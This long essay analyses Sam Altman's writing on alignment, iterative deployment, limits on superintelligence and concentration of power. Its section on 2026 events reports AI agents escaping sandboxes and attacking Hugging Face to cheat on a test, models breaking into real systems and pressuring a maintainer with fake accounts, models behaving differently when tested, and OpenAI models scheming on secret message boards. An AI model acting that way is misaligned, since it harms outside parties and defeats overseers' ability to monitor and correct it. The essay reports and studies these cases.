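Altman's definition of alignment assumes that people have a collective wish for AI to follow. They may not, even if each person's wishes are perfectly clear. This could happen, for example, if three equally large groups of voters were deciding what to do about AI development.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
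| A | Stop | Slow down | Continue |
| B | Slow down | Continue | Stop |
| C | Continue | Stop | Slow down |

Group C might like slowing down least, because it gives up some of the benefits without removing the danger. Two of the three groups would then prefer stopping to slowing down, two would prefer slowing down to continuing, and two would prefer continuing to stopping, so whichever option an AI chose, a majority would prefer another. The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century, and in 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can always satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions.

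OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, which Altman wrote with Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever in May 2023, proposed that people around the world should democratically decide the bounds for AI systems, but acknowledged that the company didn't yet know how to design a mechanism for this. In his June 2025 essay, Altman was still asking the world to start a conversation about how to define "collective alignment".

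Mowshowitz sees a contradiction between the two steps. An AI that acts on humanity's collective long-term wishes must sometimes refuse its own user, yet Altman also wants users to have a lot of freedom. Altman probably means that society sets the outer bounds and each user decides everything within them, which would reconcile the two aims. But alignment then means obeying a user within certain rules, which is a more modest goal than serving what everyone really wants, and its value depends on who writes the rules.

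### Learning by releasing

Altman's two posts from early 2025 take a more practical approach to safety, which is iterative deployment. He defends it in *Reflections*, and in *Three Observations* he adds that OpenAI launches products "early and often" partly to give society and the technology time to "co-evolve". When two safety leaders left OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety was taking a back seat, Altman and Brockman had similarly replied that there was "no proven playbook" for reaching AGI and that empirical understanding could help, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns*.

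OpenAI made its fullest case for gradual deployment in *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025. It now sees AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems, each of which teaches developers how to make the next one safe, and so it argues that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI used to imagine AGI as a single moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. On that view, developers could only practise for the moment by treating existing systems with far more caution than their abilities seemed to need, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it initially held back its GPT-2 model.

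The flattering version of GPT-4o shows how well public release can expose problems that laboratory tests miss. OpenAI's pre-release tests had looked good, although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Users noticed the problem within days, and the company restored the old version, with fairly little harm done.

That error was easy to see and easy to undo. Other errors may not be.

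| | People can undo the damage | People can't undo the damage |
|---|---|---|
| People notice the error | A chatbot flatters its users, and the company restores the old version | A company publishes a model that can help design a pathogen, and can't recall the copies |
| People don't notice the error | A coding model leaves security holes that engineers can fix once they find them | A system behaves well until nobody can switch it off |

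Iterative deployment works best in the top left corner of the table. In the bottom left it works only after a delay, and in the right-hand column learning comes after the harm. OpenAI partly accepts these limits. It expects that some future models may be too risky for ordinary release, and suggests limiting them to trusted users or releasing only the tools the models develop. It also warns that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

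The main dispute is over how far those lessons carry over. Mowshowitz argues in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that AI progress has already had several sudden changes, and that many current trends in AI behaviour would reverse in sufficiently capable systems. One plausible reason is that a weak model that tries to deceive its developers usually fails, so they catch and correct it, while a much stronger model might succeed. Developers couldn't foresee this from the good behaviour of weaker models. Faster AI research makes the problem worse by shortening the time each model is publicly available before its successor arrives.

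Iterative deployment is also in some tension with solving alignment first. In the June plan, developers guarantee alignment before distributing the technology widely, while in *Reflections* they learn to make it safe by releasing it. Altman could reconcile the two by using releases of weaker systems to work out the guarantee he wants for superintelligence. But he also writes that the takeoff has started, so there may be few weaker systems left to learn from. If superintelligence arrived before the guarantee, OpenAI would have to either hold it back, perhaps while competitors released theirs, or release it without the guarantee. Altman doesn't say in the essay which he would choose.

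### Altman's earlier warnings

Altman wrote much more bluntly about these dangers in a February 2015 blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, which called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He explained that a system indifferent to people might wipe them out while pursuing some other goal that needed the same resources. In a second part, he asked governments to regulate the technology and suggested, among other things, that self-improving software should need a person's approval before each new round of improvement.

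In May 2023, Altman signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war" (quoted in Bensinger et al.). *Governance of superintelligence*, published the same month, suggested that developers could agree to limit how much AI capability grew each year.

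The word "extinction" doesn't appear in any of the three essays. Altman mentions "extremely high-stakes challenges" in *The Intelligence Age* and accepts in *The Gentle Singularity* that "some things will go really wrong", but he expects society to learn from its mistakes and adapt quickly. He never discusses a mistake that would leave people unable to correct later ones, such as losing control of a superintelligence.

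He says equally little about weapons. In *Three Observations*, he hopes to give everyone "unlimited genius to direct however they can imagine", which would include people who want to build a biological weapon. OpenAI has since taken up this problem in *Introducing AI Futures*, writing that a world where any malicious individual could easily harm thousands or millions of people hasn't struck the right balance of power.

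The essays also contain no test for when to stop development, although OpenAI already had one. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* sets thresholds for AI's ability to help with biological and chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks and improve itself. A model could reach the highest level, "Critical", for self-improvement by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeping up that pace for several months. OpenAI would then halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

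Two months later, Altman wrote hopefully about doing a decade's research in a month. Under the simplified version of Cotra's model, that would speed up overall AI progress about 5.4-fold. The more ambitious case in his essay is therefore just past the point at which OpenAI's own rules call for a halt. Short posts like these need not reproduce a technical policy, but Altman could have mentioned it in a sentence so that readers knew OpenAI had considered stopping.

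### What went wrong in 2026

In July 2026, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing software. It reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to try to cheat on one of OpenAI's internal tests. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Altman said within days that "we are now, like, in the singularity". By December he was saying we were on its "eve" instead. Brian Jackson, an analyst quoted in the same article, didn't think the singularity had arrived. He said that escaping the sandbox and getting out of control would be one part of it, but that it would also take an AI that set its own goals and could sustain itself, which hadn't happened. The agent was pursuing a task that people had given it, and OpenAI could still shut it down.

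Other companies' models behaved similarly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real. It found no attempt at concealment.

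In a separate incident, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the institute reported that it replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. The model attacked just as often, even though it often recognized, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. The institute said that nobody was harmed.

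OpenAI responded to the events of the summer by slowing down model development. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which it published on 18 August, cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI promised more secure research environments and more monitoring of models' written reasoning. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training efforts and shifted resources to safety.

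A month later, another agent escaped from a training sandbox, and OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models. SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), an AI-written digest of a report in The Verge, states that the pause began on 20 September and that OpenAI had disclosed other incidents in which agents leaked users' images and probed government websites. The safeguards announced in August were either not ready or inadequate.

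These incidents don't show that ordinary use of AI is out of control. Several took place in tests that asked models to attack computers, and more than a billion people use AI without anything like this happening to them. People also noticed the problems, stopped the models and published what they learned, much as Altman would hope. But the models escaped during training or internal testing, before public release. A company that relies on gradual release to limit harm must be able to contain its unreleased models, and in 2026 the leading companies repeatedly failed to do that.

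The follow-up tests also show how hard it is to tell whether a fix has worked. The UK institute found that newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested, so they may have become safer or may have become better at recognizing a test. *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, by a researcher with almost five years at OpenAI, argues that developers are losing the ability to evaluate how models behave when the models think nobody is watching. The researcher expects models to "increasingly seem aligned even when they are not" and thinks more careful pacing won't be enough to deal with the long-term risk. This is one person's judgement, but if it is right, the most important errors are moving into the bottom row of the table above.

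### Limits on superintelligence

On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Brockman, proposed a new approach in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. Downes (2026) quotes its two principles in a commentary of the same title. The first is that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and the second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its future.

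For a yardstick they chose perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist had recommended eight days earlier. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that much of modern AI's ability comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. Perplexity measures how well a model does this after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Suppose a text has N tokens and the model gave the i-th token a probability of pᵢ before seeing it. The model's loss is

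L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

and its perplexity is e^L. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

OpenAI measures this on private computer code that it keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and models began to solve open mathematical problems once the loss had fallen to about 0.76. This is equivalent to perplexity falling from about 2.7 to 2.1. Small errors matter on such a short scale, because a difference of 0.05 in the loss is more than a fifth of the gap between the first ChatGPT and a system that does original mathematics.

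The advantages of perplexity are that it is a single number developers already track and that it reflects better algorithms as well as more computing power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, called it a good candidate and thanked OpenAI for publishing its figures at some disadvantage to itself. But perplexity can't show how smart an AI is relative to people, which is what Altman and Brockman want to limit. In a 2022 experiment, *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that even fairly small models already beat people at predicting the next token. Someone would therefore need another way to decide what level of perplexity means an AI is too far above human ability.

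Altman and Brockman don't name a level. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they tied the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what models do, but that they didn't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. People may already be losing the ability to monitor models. In September, *An Alien Mind* (Mowshowitz, 2026) called Astra's "lack of monitorability" alarming.

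Downes thought the whole proposal was a fancy way of saying that there are no limits, which is too harsh on a company that had stopped training its best models two months earlier. But his complaint does apply to the idea that limits can rise as people become more capable. If "people" means people equipped with AI, every improvement in AI raises the limit, so the limit wouldn't restrain anything. The proposal needs a definition of human ability that doesn't change as AI improves.

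### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December by publishing the company's loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) agreed with the aim and wrote that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. But he thought a limit based on perplexity would have serious drawbacks.

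The main problem with perplexity is that it misses everything that happens after pretraining. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for good answers or completed tasks. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 and so should be smarter by OpenAI's measure, but it scores 137 against o3's 149. A limit on loss alone could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

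In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under such a cap. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved 52% as fast as the best models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%), so a cap would at most roughly halve the pace of progress. Ivanov doubts that the figure carries over neatly to the leading companies' private models, especially if a cap pushed them to work harder on everything else. If it did, a cap would slow Anthropic to about its pace before the recent doubling.

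Kaplan also warns that a company could game the measure by changing its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. He also fears that limiting pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous stage. Anthropic uses thousands of environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some of the recent incidents. A model rewarded for exploiting a badly designed task may learn to exploit other things.

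The companies' figures aren't comparable either, because each company tests its models on its own code. An independent body could test all their models on the same secret text, but the companies would have to give it access. The Rupture Brief notes that Kaplan raises the idea of outside evaluators working inside the companies, which neither OpenAI post does. He would also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. These additions would make a limit much harder to cheat, but also harder to agree on.

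Anthropic announced its own restrictions on the same day as Altman's proposal. Landymore reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" on AI development and delayed pretraining of the company's next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Two weeks is a short time to find a hidden flaw in a model, but the rule is more specific than OpenAI's proposal, which gives no figures.

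### A revision of the essays

Altman went further in his December podcast interview, where Sanders quotes him as saying that his confidence in starting full recursive self-improvement without something going wrong for people was "not super-high". He thought limiting the speed and extent of self-improvement mattered more than giving everyone access to new models before companies used them for automated research. In the essays, by contrast, he emphasizes wide access above almost everything else.

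One could read the new limits as completing the June 2025 plan, in which Altman said alignment must come first, because they would hold superintelligence back until safeguards were ready. As in the essays, he still wants to build smarter AI and thinks society should decide how far it may go. He doesn't expect a "forever limit", because he thinks people will get smarter too.

But the November statement changes the reasoning behind the plan. In June 2025, solving alignment was enough to justify spreading superintelligence to everyone. Altman and Brockman now write that even with "perfectly aligned AI", something vastly beyond our understanding "may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). If that is right, a company could solve alignment completely and still not be justified in spreading superintelligence.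 Altman had also written that we don't know how far beyond human intelligence we can go, "but we are about to find out". He now wants people to decide how far to go first.

This revises Altman's position and in some ways returns to what he believed before the essays. In 2015 he suggested requiring human approval before each round of self-improvement, and his 2023 proposal included a limit on the growth of AI capability. In June 2025 he left open what OpenAI would do if superintelligence became possible before people could control it. He now says OpenAI would not build it.

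His company's rules make that promise harder to rely on. The April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announces the change and stays more protective than the rival. The rule is understandable for a company that fears falling behind, but it makes OpenAI's caution depend on how its least careful competitor behaves. Altman and Brockman say that shared limits are needed for this reason, but so far no other company has agreed to them.

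## Who would hold power in the world the essays describe, and who would set its rules?

Altman discusses power in each of the three essays, usually in only a sentence or two. Each passage leaves open something that a government or company would have to settle before acting on it.

| What Altman writes | Where | What he leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Without enough infrastructure, AI will become mostly a tool for the rich and a cause of wars | *The Intelligence Age* | Who owns the infrastructure once there is enough of it |
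| The balance of power between capital and labour "could easily get messed up" | *Three Observations* | What the "early intervention" would be, and who would pay for it |
| Authoritarian governments may use AI for mass surveillance | *Three Observations* | What would stop an elected government or a company from doing the same |
| Superintelligence should be "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country" | *The Gentle Singularity* | How much is too much, and who could break up a concentration |
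| Users should have a lot of freedom within "broad bounds" | *The Gentle Singularity* | Who sets the bounds, and how they bind AI companies |

Altman uses the phrase "good governance" only in a parenthesis, where he writes that abundant intelligence and energy "(and good governance)" could theoretically give people anything else. He explains where the intelligence and energy will come from but doesn't explain how good governance will come about.

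Altman had been more specific two years earlier. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), he, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The new body would cover any AI project above a certain level of capability or computing power, and could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. None of the three essays repeats this proposal.

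### Who sets the "broad bounds"?

Altman says society has to decide on the bounds, but for now each AI company sets most of them for its own products. OpenAI's are in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. In the October 2026 version, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI instructs its models to serve what people value within firm boundaries that it sets. It is good that outsiders can read and criticize these rules, but users didn't vote for them and OpenAI can rewrite them.

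It isn't obvious who should vote, because people all over the world use ChatGPT and they disagree about blasphemy, drugs, sex and criticism of governments. The 2023 proposal offered a partial answer: the international agency would deal with threats to human survival, and each country would decide what an AI may say. That division would have been a starting point for Altman's "conversation" about bounds.

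In OpenAI's April 2026 principles, Altman went further than in the essays. He wrote that key decisions about AI should come from democratic processes and be "not just made by AI labs", but he didn't say which decisions or which processes. He also wrote that OpenAI might at times have to give up some of its users' empowerment for more resilience, but didn't say who would decide when. TechRadar's *‘We will learn quickly and course-correct’* compared the principles with *The Gentle Singularity* and found that they were softer and left the company more flexibility. Some flexibility is sensible when the technology changes every few months, but it is less reassuring in a promise to share power, because the company that made the promise also interprets it.

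OpenAI's board once had the power to overrule its chief executive, and it briefly fired Altman in November 2023. James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, recounts in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that employees threatened to leave en masse and that Microsoft, OpenAI's main funder, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. The board may have been wrong to fire him, and it explained its decision badly. Still, its legal authority gave it little control once the staff and the money could go elsewhere. Any outside body that tried to set limits for an AI company would need a way to deal with the same threat.

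### Why cheap access may not spread power

Altman's main remedy for concentrated power is to make AI cheap, which he thinks might achieve much of what a "compute budget" for everyone would. Cheap AI would certainly let people do more. But power depends partly on what a person can do compared with others, and a lower price helps everyone who buys, including people who are already powerful.

Altman's own observations show the difficulty. If intelligence is the log of resources, the gap between a company with resources R₁ and a person with resources R₂ is

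I₁ − I₂ = ln R₁ − ln R₂ = ln(R₁ / R₂)

When compute becomes ten times cheaper, a company and a person can each buy ten times as much, so the ratio of their compute and the gap between their AIs' intelligence stay the same. Suppose the company's AI has intelligence level 3 and the person's has level 1, and cheaper compute raises each by one level. If value grows exponentially with intelligence (V = e^I), the company's AI is worth about 7 times as much as the person's before and after the price drop.

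But Altman's third observation is that value grows faster than exponentially. With V = e^(I²), the company's AI is worth about 3,000 times as much before the change and about 160,000 times as much after it. Everyone is better off, but the gap is much wider. This isn't a forecast, because there is little evidence for the third observation. But Altman uses that observation to justify investment, and if it is true, it also undermines his hope that low prices will spread power.

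Differences in spending on computing power are already very large. On the podcast *Cheeky Pint* in October 2026, Altman said that OpenAI had used about $10 million of computing power on a single proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI创始人奥特曼谈Codex宕机、Token计费争议与多智能体算力竞赛* (2026). A subscriber paying $20 a month would take about 42,000 years to spend that much. Anyone can benefit from the proof once OpenAI publishes it, but a company that spent $10 million on a trading strategy or a plan to influence an election would keep the result to itself.

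A compute budget would narrow the gap, but each person's budget would be small for now. If everyone had an equal share of all the AI chips sold as of 2025, each person would get about 3.7 watts of continuous computing, or 88 watt-hours a day. At the typical rates given earlier, that is enough for about 260 short chat answers or a little over half of one coding agent's task. The share would grow as companies built more data centres. But recipients wouldn't own the machines, and whoever issued the budget could cut it, attach conditions to it or exclude the best models.

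In a 2026 speech summarized in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman*, Altman said that most of the world's intellectual capacity might be inside data centres by the end of 2028, though he acknowledged that he could be wrong. Ownership would matter even more if that happened. In the same speech, he said that concentrating AI in one company or country would be ruinous, and warned against accepting "effective totalitarianism in exchange for a cure for cancer".

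Windows on Theory, the blog of Boaz Barak, who reviewed drafts of *Three Observations*, makes this point about ownership more directly than Altman does. Its post *All Watched Over* (2026) describes the Californian hobbyists of the 1970s who wanted to take computing away from IBM and the military. They succeeded because computers became small and cheap enough to own. AI has gone the other way because the scaling laws reward ever larger data centres. The few who can afford them might capture all the economic value they create, and the post acknowledges that concentration of power could be the "default path", though not an inevitable one.

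This is also how AI could upset the balance between capital and labour. Companies need workers today, so workers can bargain for a share of what companies earn. If AI can do their jobs, that income goes to whoever owns the AI. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) examines an extreme version, in which human-level AI radically concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. He calls this a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome, and thinks AI could also bring unprecedented human freedom.

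### Gradual disempowerment

Most accounts of concentrated power involve somebody who seizes it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose power without a coup, a rebellious AI or any sudden jump in capability. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
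2. People keep these systems on their side partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The systems also need human labour and thought, which may matter more.
3. If AI can do the work better or more cheaply, the systems need people less, and votes and strikes lose much of their force.
4. These systems already reward some harmful behaviour, and AI will be better than people at collecting those rewards.
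5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. A rich industry can buy favourable laws, for example, and then use them to get richer.
6. People eventually lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and perhaps even to secure what they need to survive.

Most of the argument depends on the second step. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP and pay for labour about 60%. Businesses make what ordinary people want because those people have wages to spend. States depend on people in a similar way. Individual income taxes and payroll taxes supply more than four-fifths of American federal revenue, and governments also need soldiers, police and officials, any of whom can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to "rentier states", which are funded largely by oil and tend to be less accountable to their citizens.

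The third step depends on competition. A company that insists on human approval for every decision may lose to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps people in its armed forces may fear one that has automated its own. Each can therefore hand over control for sensible reasons even if nobody wants the overall result. Kulveit and colleagues expect the early stages could look like success, with fast growth, less crime and efficient public services, while citizens find it increasingly hard to change anything.

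This is a serious problem for Altman because he treats gradual change as reassuring. In *The Gentle Singularity* he expects a new social contract to emerge so slowly that people will notice how much has changed only when they look back decades later. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, by then people may be unable to reverse the change. Solving alignment in the usual sense wouldn't prevent this, because even if every AI followed its instructions faithfully, the companies and governments giving them could need people less and less.

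The obvious remedies have drawbacks too. OpenAI's proposed public wealth fund would replace some lost wages but leave citizens dependent on a state that no longer needed their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because it would fix the economic problem by relying more on governments to behave well. They suggest measuring how many important decisions people still make, requiring human oversight of some of them and taxing AI revenue. But every such rule sacrifices some profit or speed, so companies and countries have a reason to evade it. They write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

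The argument is strong on incentives but weaker on how quickly or completely they would take effect. Retired people are a partial counterexample, because most no longer work yet are among the most influential voters in rich democracies. Norway was a democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, so institutions can survive large revenues that don't come from taxpayers. Neither case quite matches what Kulveit and colleagues describe, because most Norwegians still work and pay tax, and the workers who fund today's pensions expect pensions themselves.

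*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose their influence. This assumption is questionable because advanced chips depend on long supply chains, which need stable governments, skilled workers and customers with money. If people's loss of influence made societies poorer or less stable, AI development might stall before the last step, but people would still have suffered the earlier ones.

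### The same worry inside OpenAI

OpenAI's website now carries a similar argument. *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026) launched the blog of the company's new Strategic Futures team in August 2026, though Dean Ball was writing for himself and not for the company. He argues that political power has always depended on the cooperation of many people, who staffed the army and the bureaucracy and paid for both. If machines can enforce the law and data centres can supply the revenue, rulers may no longer need that cooperation. He warns that people could be losing their power even while they continue to vote.

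Ball takes his remedy from the American founders, particularly James Madison, who doubted that written rules alone, which he called "parchment barriers", could restrain people who wanted power. The founders set strong institutions against one another so that none could dominate, rather than spreading power as thinly as possible. Ball wants a similar balance for AI and thinks extreme decentralization would fail because it would also empower malicious people.

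Ball's most practical suggestion is that when an AI system does something that could seriously affect bystanders' safety or property, investigators should be able to trace the action to a responsible person or organization. He also wants people to be able to use AI anonymously in many settings. These aims conflict when nobody knows in advance which uses will be dangerous, and Ball admits that his principles are in tension. Still, his proposals are much more specific than Altman's essays about what good governance might require.

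### Would many competing AIs keep one another in check?

Altman wants many AIs so that power is not concentrated in one. Cheeky Pint titled its October interview with him *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*, and Huxiu reports that he would rather have a trillion AIs slightly above human level than one vastly superior AI. He also criticized the industry for dwelling on unemployment, loss of control and surveillance states.

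Ramez Naam makes the case at more length in *Two AI Futures to Choose From* (2026), which compares two ways to make powerful AI safe. In one, the most trustworthy developers build a single, perfectly designed superintelligence. In the other, nearly everyone has access to capable AI, and safety comes from many people and systems checking one another. Naam prefers the second because free societies with many centres of power have historically been more resilient. He accepts that there will be accidents and malicious uses, and puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks AI is too dangerous for such a world. Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* similarly makes the balance of power "the foundation of safety".

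There is good historical reason to distrust letting a government or company control all advanced AI for everyone's safety. Windows on Theory points out that America did have Soviet spies in the McCarthy period, and that the National Security Agency's targets included real terrorists. In both cases, the government responded to a real threat by taking away freedoms in ways that many people later regretted. Whoever controlled all advanced AI would be much more tempted to do the same, and nobody could easily take the power back.

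But the balance of power depends on how many independent people and organizations control the AIs, rather than on how many AIs there are. A trillion AIs, about 120 for every person alive, could all be copies of one company's model running in its data centres. That company could then change or stop them all with one update, and they might all share the same flaw.

Wide access also spreads dangerous abilities. If one person in ten million wanted to cause mass death, there would be about 820 such people in the world, and a balance of power doesn't deter someone who has no interest in surviving. The defenders would have AI too, and in software this may be enough, because a model that finds a security hole can help to close it. Biology is harder to defend, because someone might plan a pathogen in days, while a vaccine has to go through trials and then be given to billions of people. In his 2026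 principles, Altman names new pathogens as a danger that no single AI company can handle, and calls for defences that work against any pathogen.

Platformer, a technology newsletter, objected that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was redefining AI safety as a question of who has power, when people may be unable to control the systems at all. Giving everyone a copy of an AI would not put them in control of it if nobody can control it. The newsletter pointed to revelations that OpenAI models had schemed against the company for months on secret message boards.

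Competition also does not resolve the concern Kulveit and colleagues raise. It can prevent any one company or state from dominating, but in their account it creates the pressure to replace people. A world with a hundred evenly matched AI companies could have no monopoly and still leave ordinary citizens with very little influence.

### Rivals who can't afford to stop

The essays barely discuss rivalry between AI companies, but Altman discussed it with OpenAI's employees in October 2026, when he set out three ways the industry might develop superintelligence safely. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* first reported this, and Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026) describes the options. An international agency modelled on the IAEA could inspect the most advanced developers and impose safety requirements once their models passed a certain level.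 The leading companies could merge. Or one company could get far enough ahead to stop all the others, which The Information's headline describes as melting "everyone else's GPUs", the chips that run AI.

Altman opposed letting one company dominate and preferred the international agency, returning to an idea he had left out of the essays. But he also told employees that OpenAI couldn't give up its competitive position while it waited for everyone to agree. Each company may prefer that all of them slow down, yet still race because it expects the others to race. An inspector could help by showing each company what its rivals were doing, but only if governments gave the inspector access to all of them.

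OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are trying to set up their own standards body for frontier AI and hope to launch it at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Huxiu reports that they disagree about whether it should test models itself or leave that to third parties. An industry body could be quick and technically competent, but its members would be writing their own rules.

Countries have the same problem. In September 2026 the research organization RAND published a paper on American strategy for superintelligence, summarized in *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026). RAND's options include a consortium with China that pools computing power and shares control, a worldwide halt, and a strategy in which the United States leads AI development and suppresses everyone else's. Under another option, "acceleration", the United States relies on markets, competition and rapid iteration to make AI safe as a by-product.

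Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks current American AI policy is mostly acceleration, and compares it to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes. He has a stake in the subject, but if he is right, the American government isn't trying to keep superintelligence from concentrating in one country. Some of Altman's own aims work against that concentration and others favor it. In *Abundant Intelligence*, he was particularly excited to build a lot of the new infrastructure in the United States, and wanted to help the country catch up with others that were building chip plants and power stations faster.

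### Does talk of inevitability take the choice out of politics?

O'Sullivan's main charge, in a December 2025 essay in Noema, is that technology executives present superintelligence as a force of nature when it results from decisions about money, research and infrastructure. Once people accept that it is coming, he argues, they stop asking whether anyone should build it. The companies then look like the only possible guardians, and public debate looks like a dangerous delay. He adds that governments meanwhile neglect harms that AI already causes, such as the timing of warehouse workers' movements and the surveillance of protesters.

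O'Sullivan's charge fits *The Gentle Singularity* well. "The takeoff has started" makes AI development sound like something happening to Altman, though he runs one of the companies that decide how fast it goes. He invites the world to discuss how to distribute superintelligence and where the bounds should be, but he doesn't ask whether to build it. His later position supports O'Sullivan. Altman and Brockman wrote in November 2026 that OpenAI can choose never to build superintelligence rather than surrender human control. If that is true, building it was also a choice in June 2025.

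O'Sullivan is less convincing when he treats forecasts of advanced AI mainly as a way to gain power. He notes that since the mid-twentieth century, researchers have promised human-level AI within a couple of decades and repeatedly pushed the date back. But a forecast can serve the forecaster's interests and still be accurate. Less than a year after O'Sullivan's essay, a mathematician at Anthropic had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, and several companies' models had broken into outside systems. Fear of superintelligence also doesn't always discourage political choice. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for example, is more convinced of the danger than almost anyone, and it opposes building the technology.

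O'Sullivan's alternatives are still useful, because they would give people more than access to a product. He suggests that workers help decide how software manages them, that citizens' assemblies have real authority over uses such as facial recognition, and that the public or cooperatives own important computing resources. Public ownership would address a weakness in Altman's compute budget by giving people some say over the machines as well as a ration of their output. O'Sullivan also wants developers to demonstrate safety before deployment, and he wants international agreements to limit the most dangerous research, which is close to what Altman now proposes.

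### Is society setting the bounds?

Governments have set some of the bounds in the eighteen months since Altman asked the world to start discussing them. In the European Union, elected legislators debated and passed the AI Act in public, which is probably the nearest thing to the process he described. They later amended the Act to postpone its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The amendment also banned apps that use AI to make fake nude images of people, and the ban took effect in December 2026.

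The United States, where OpenAI and most of its main rivals are based, has no comparable law. Congress declined to pass a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, and President Trump tried to block such regulation by executive order in December 2025, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*. In June 2026 another order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement.

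The government has been less restrained in practice. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the result is a de facto licensing system.

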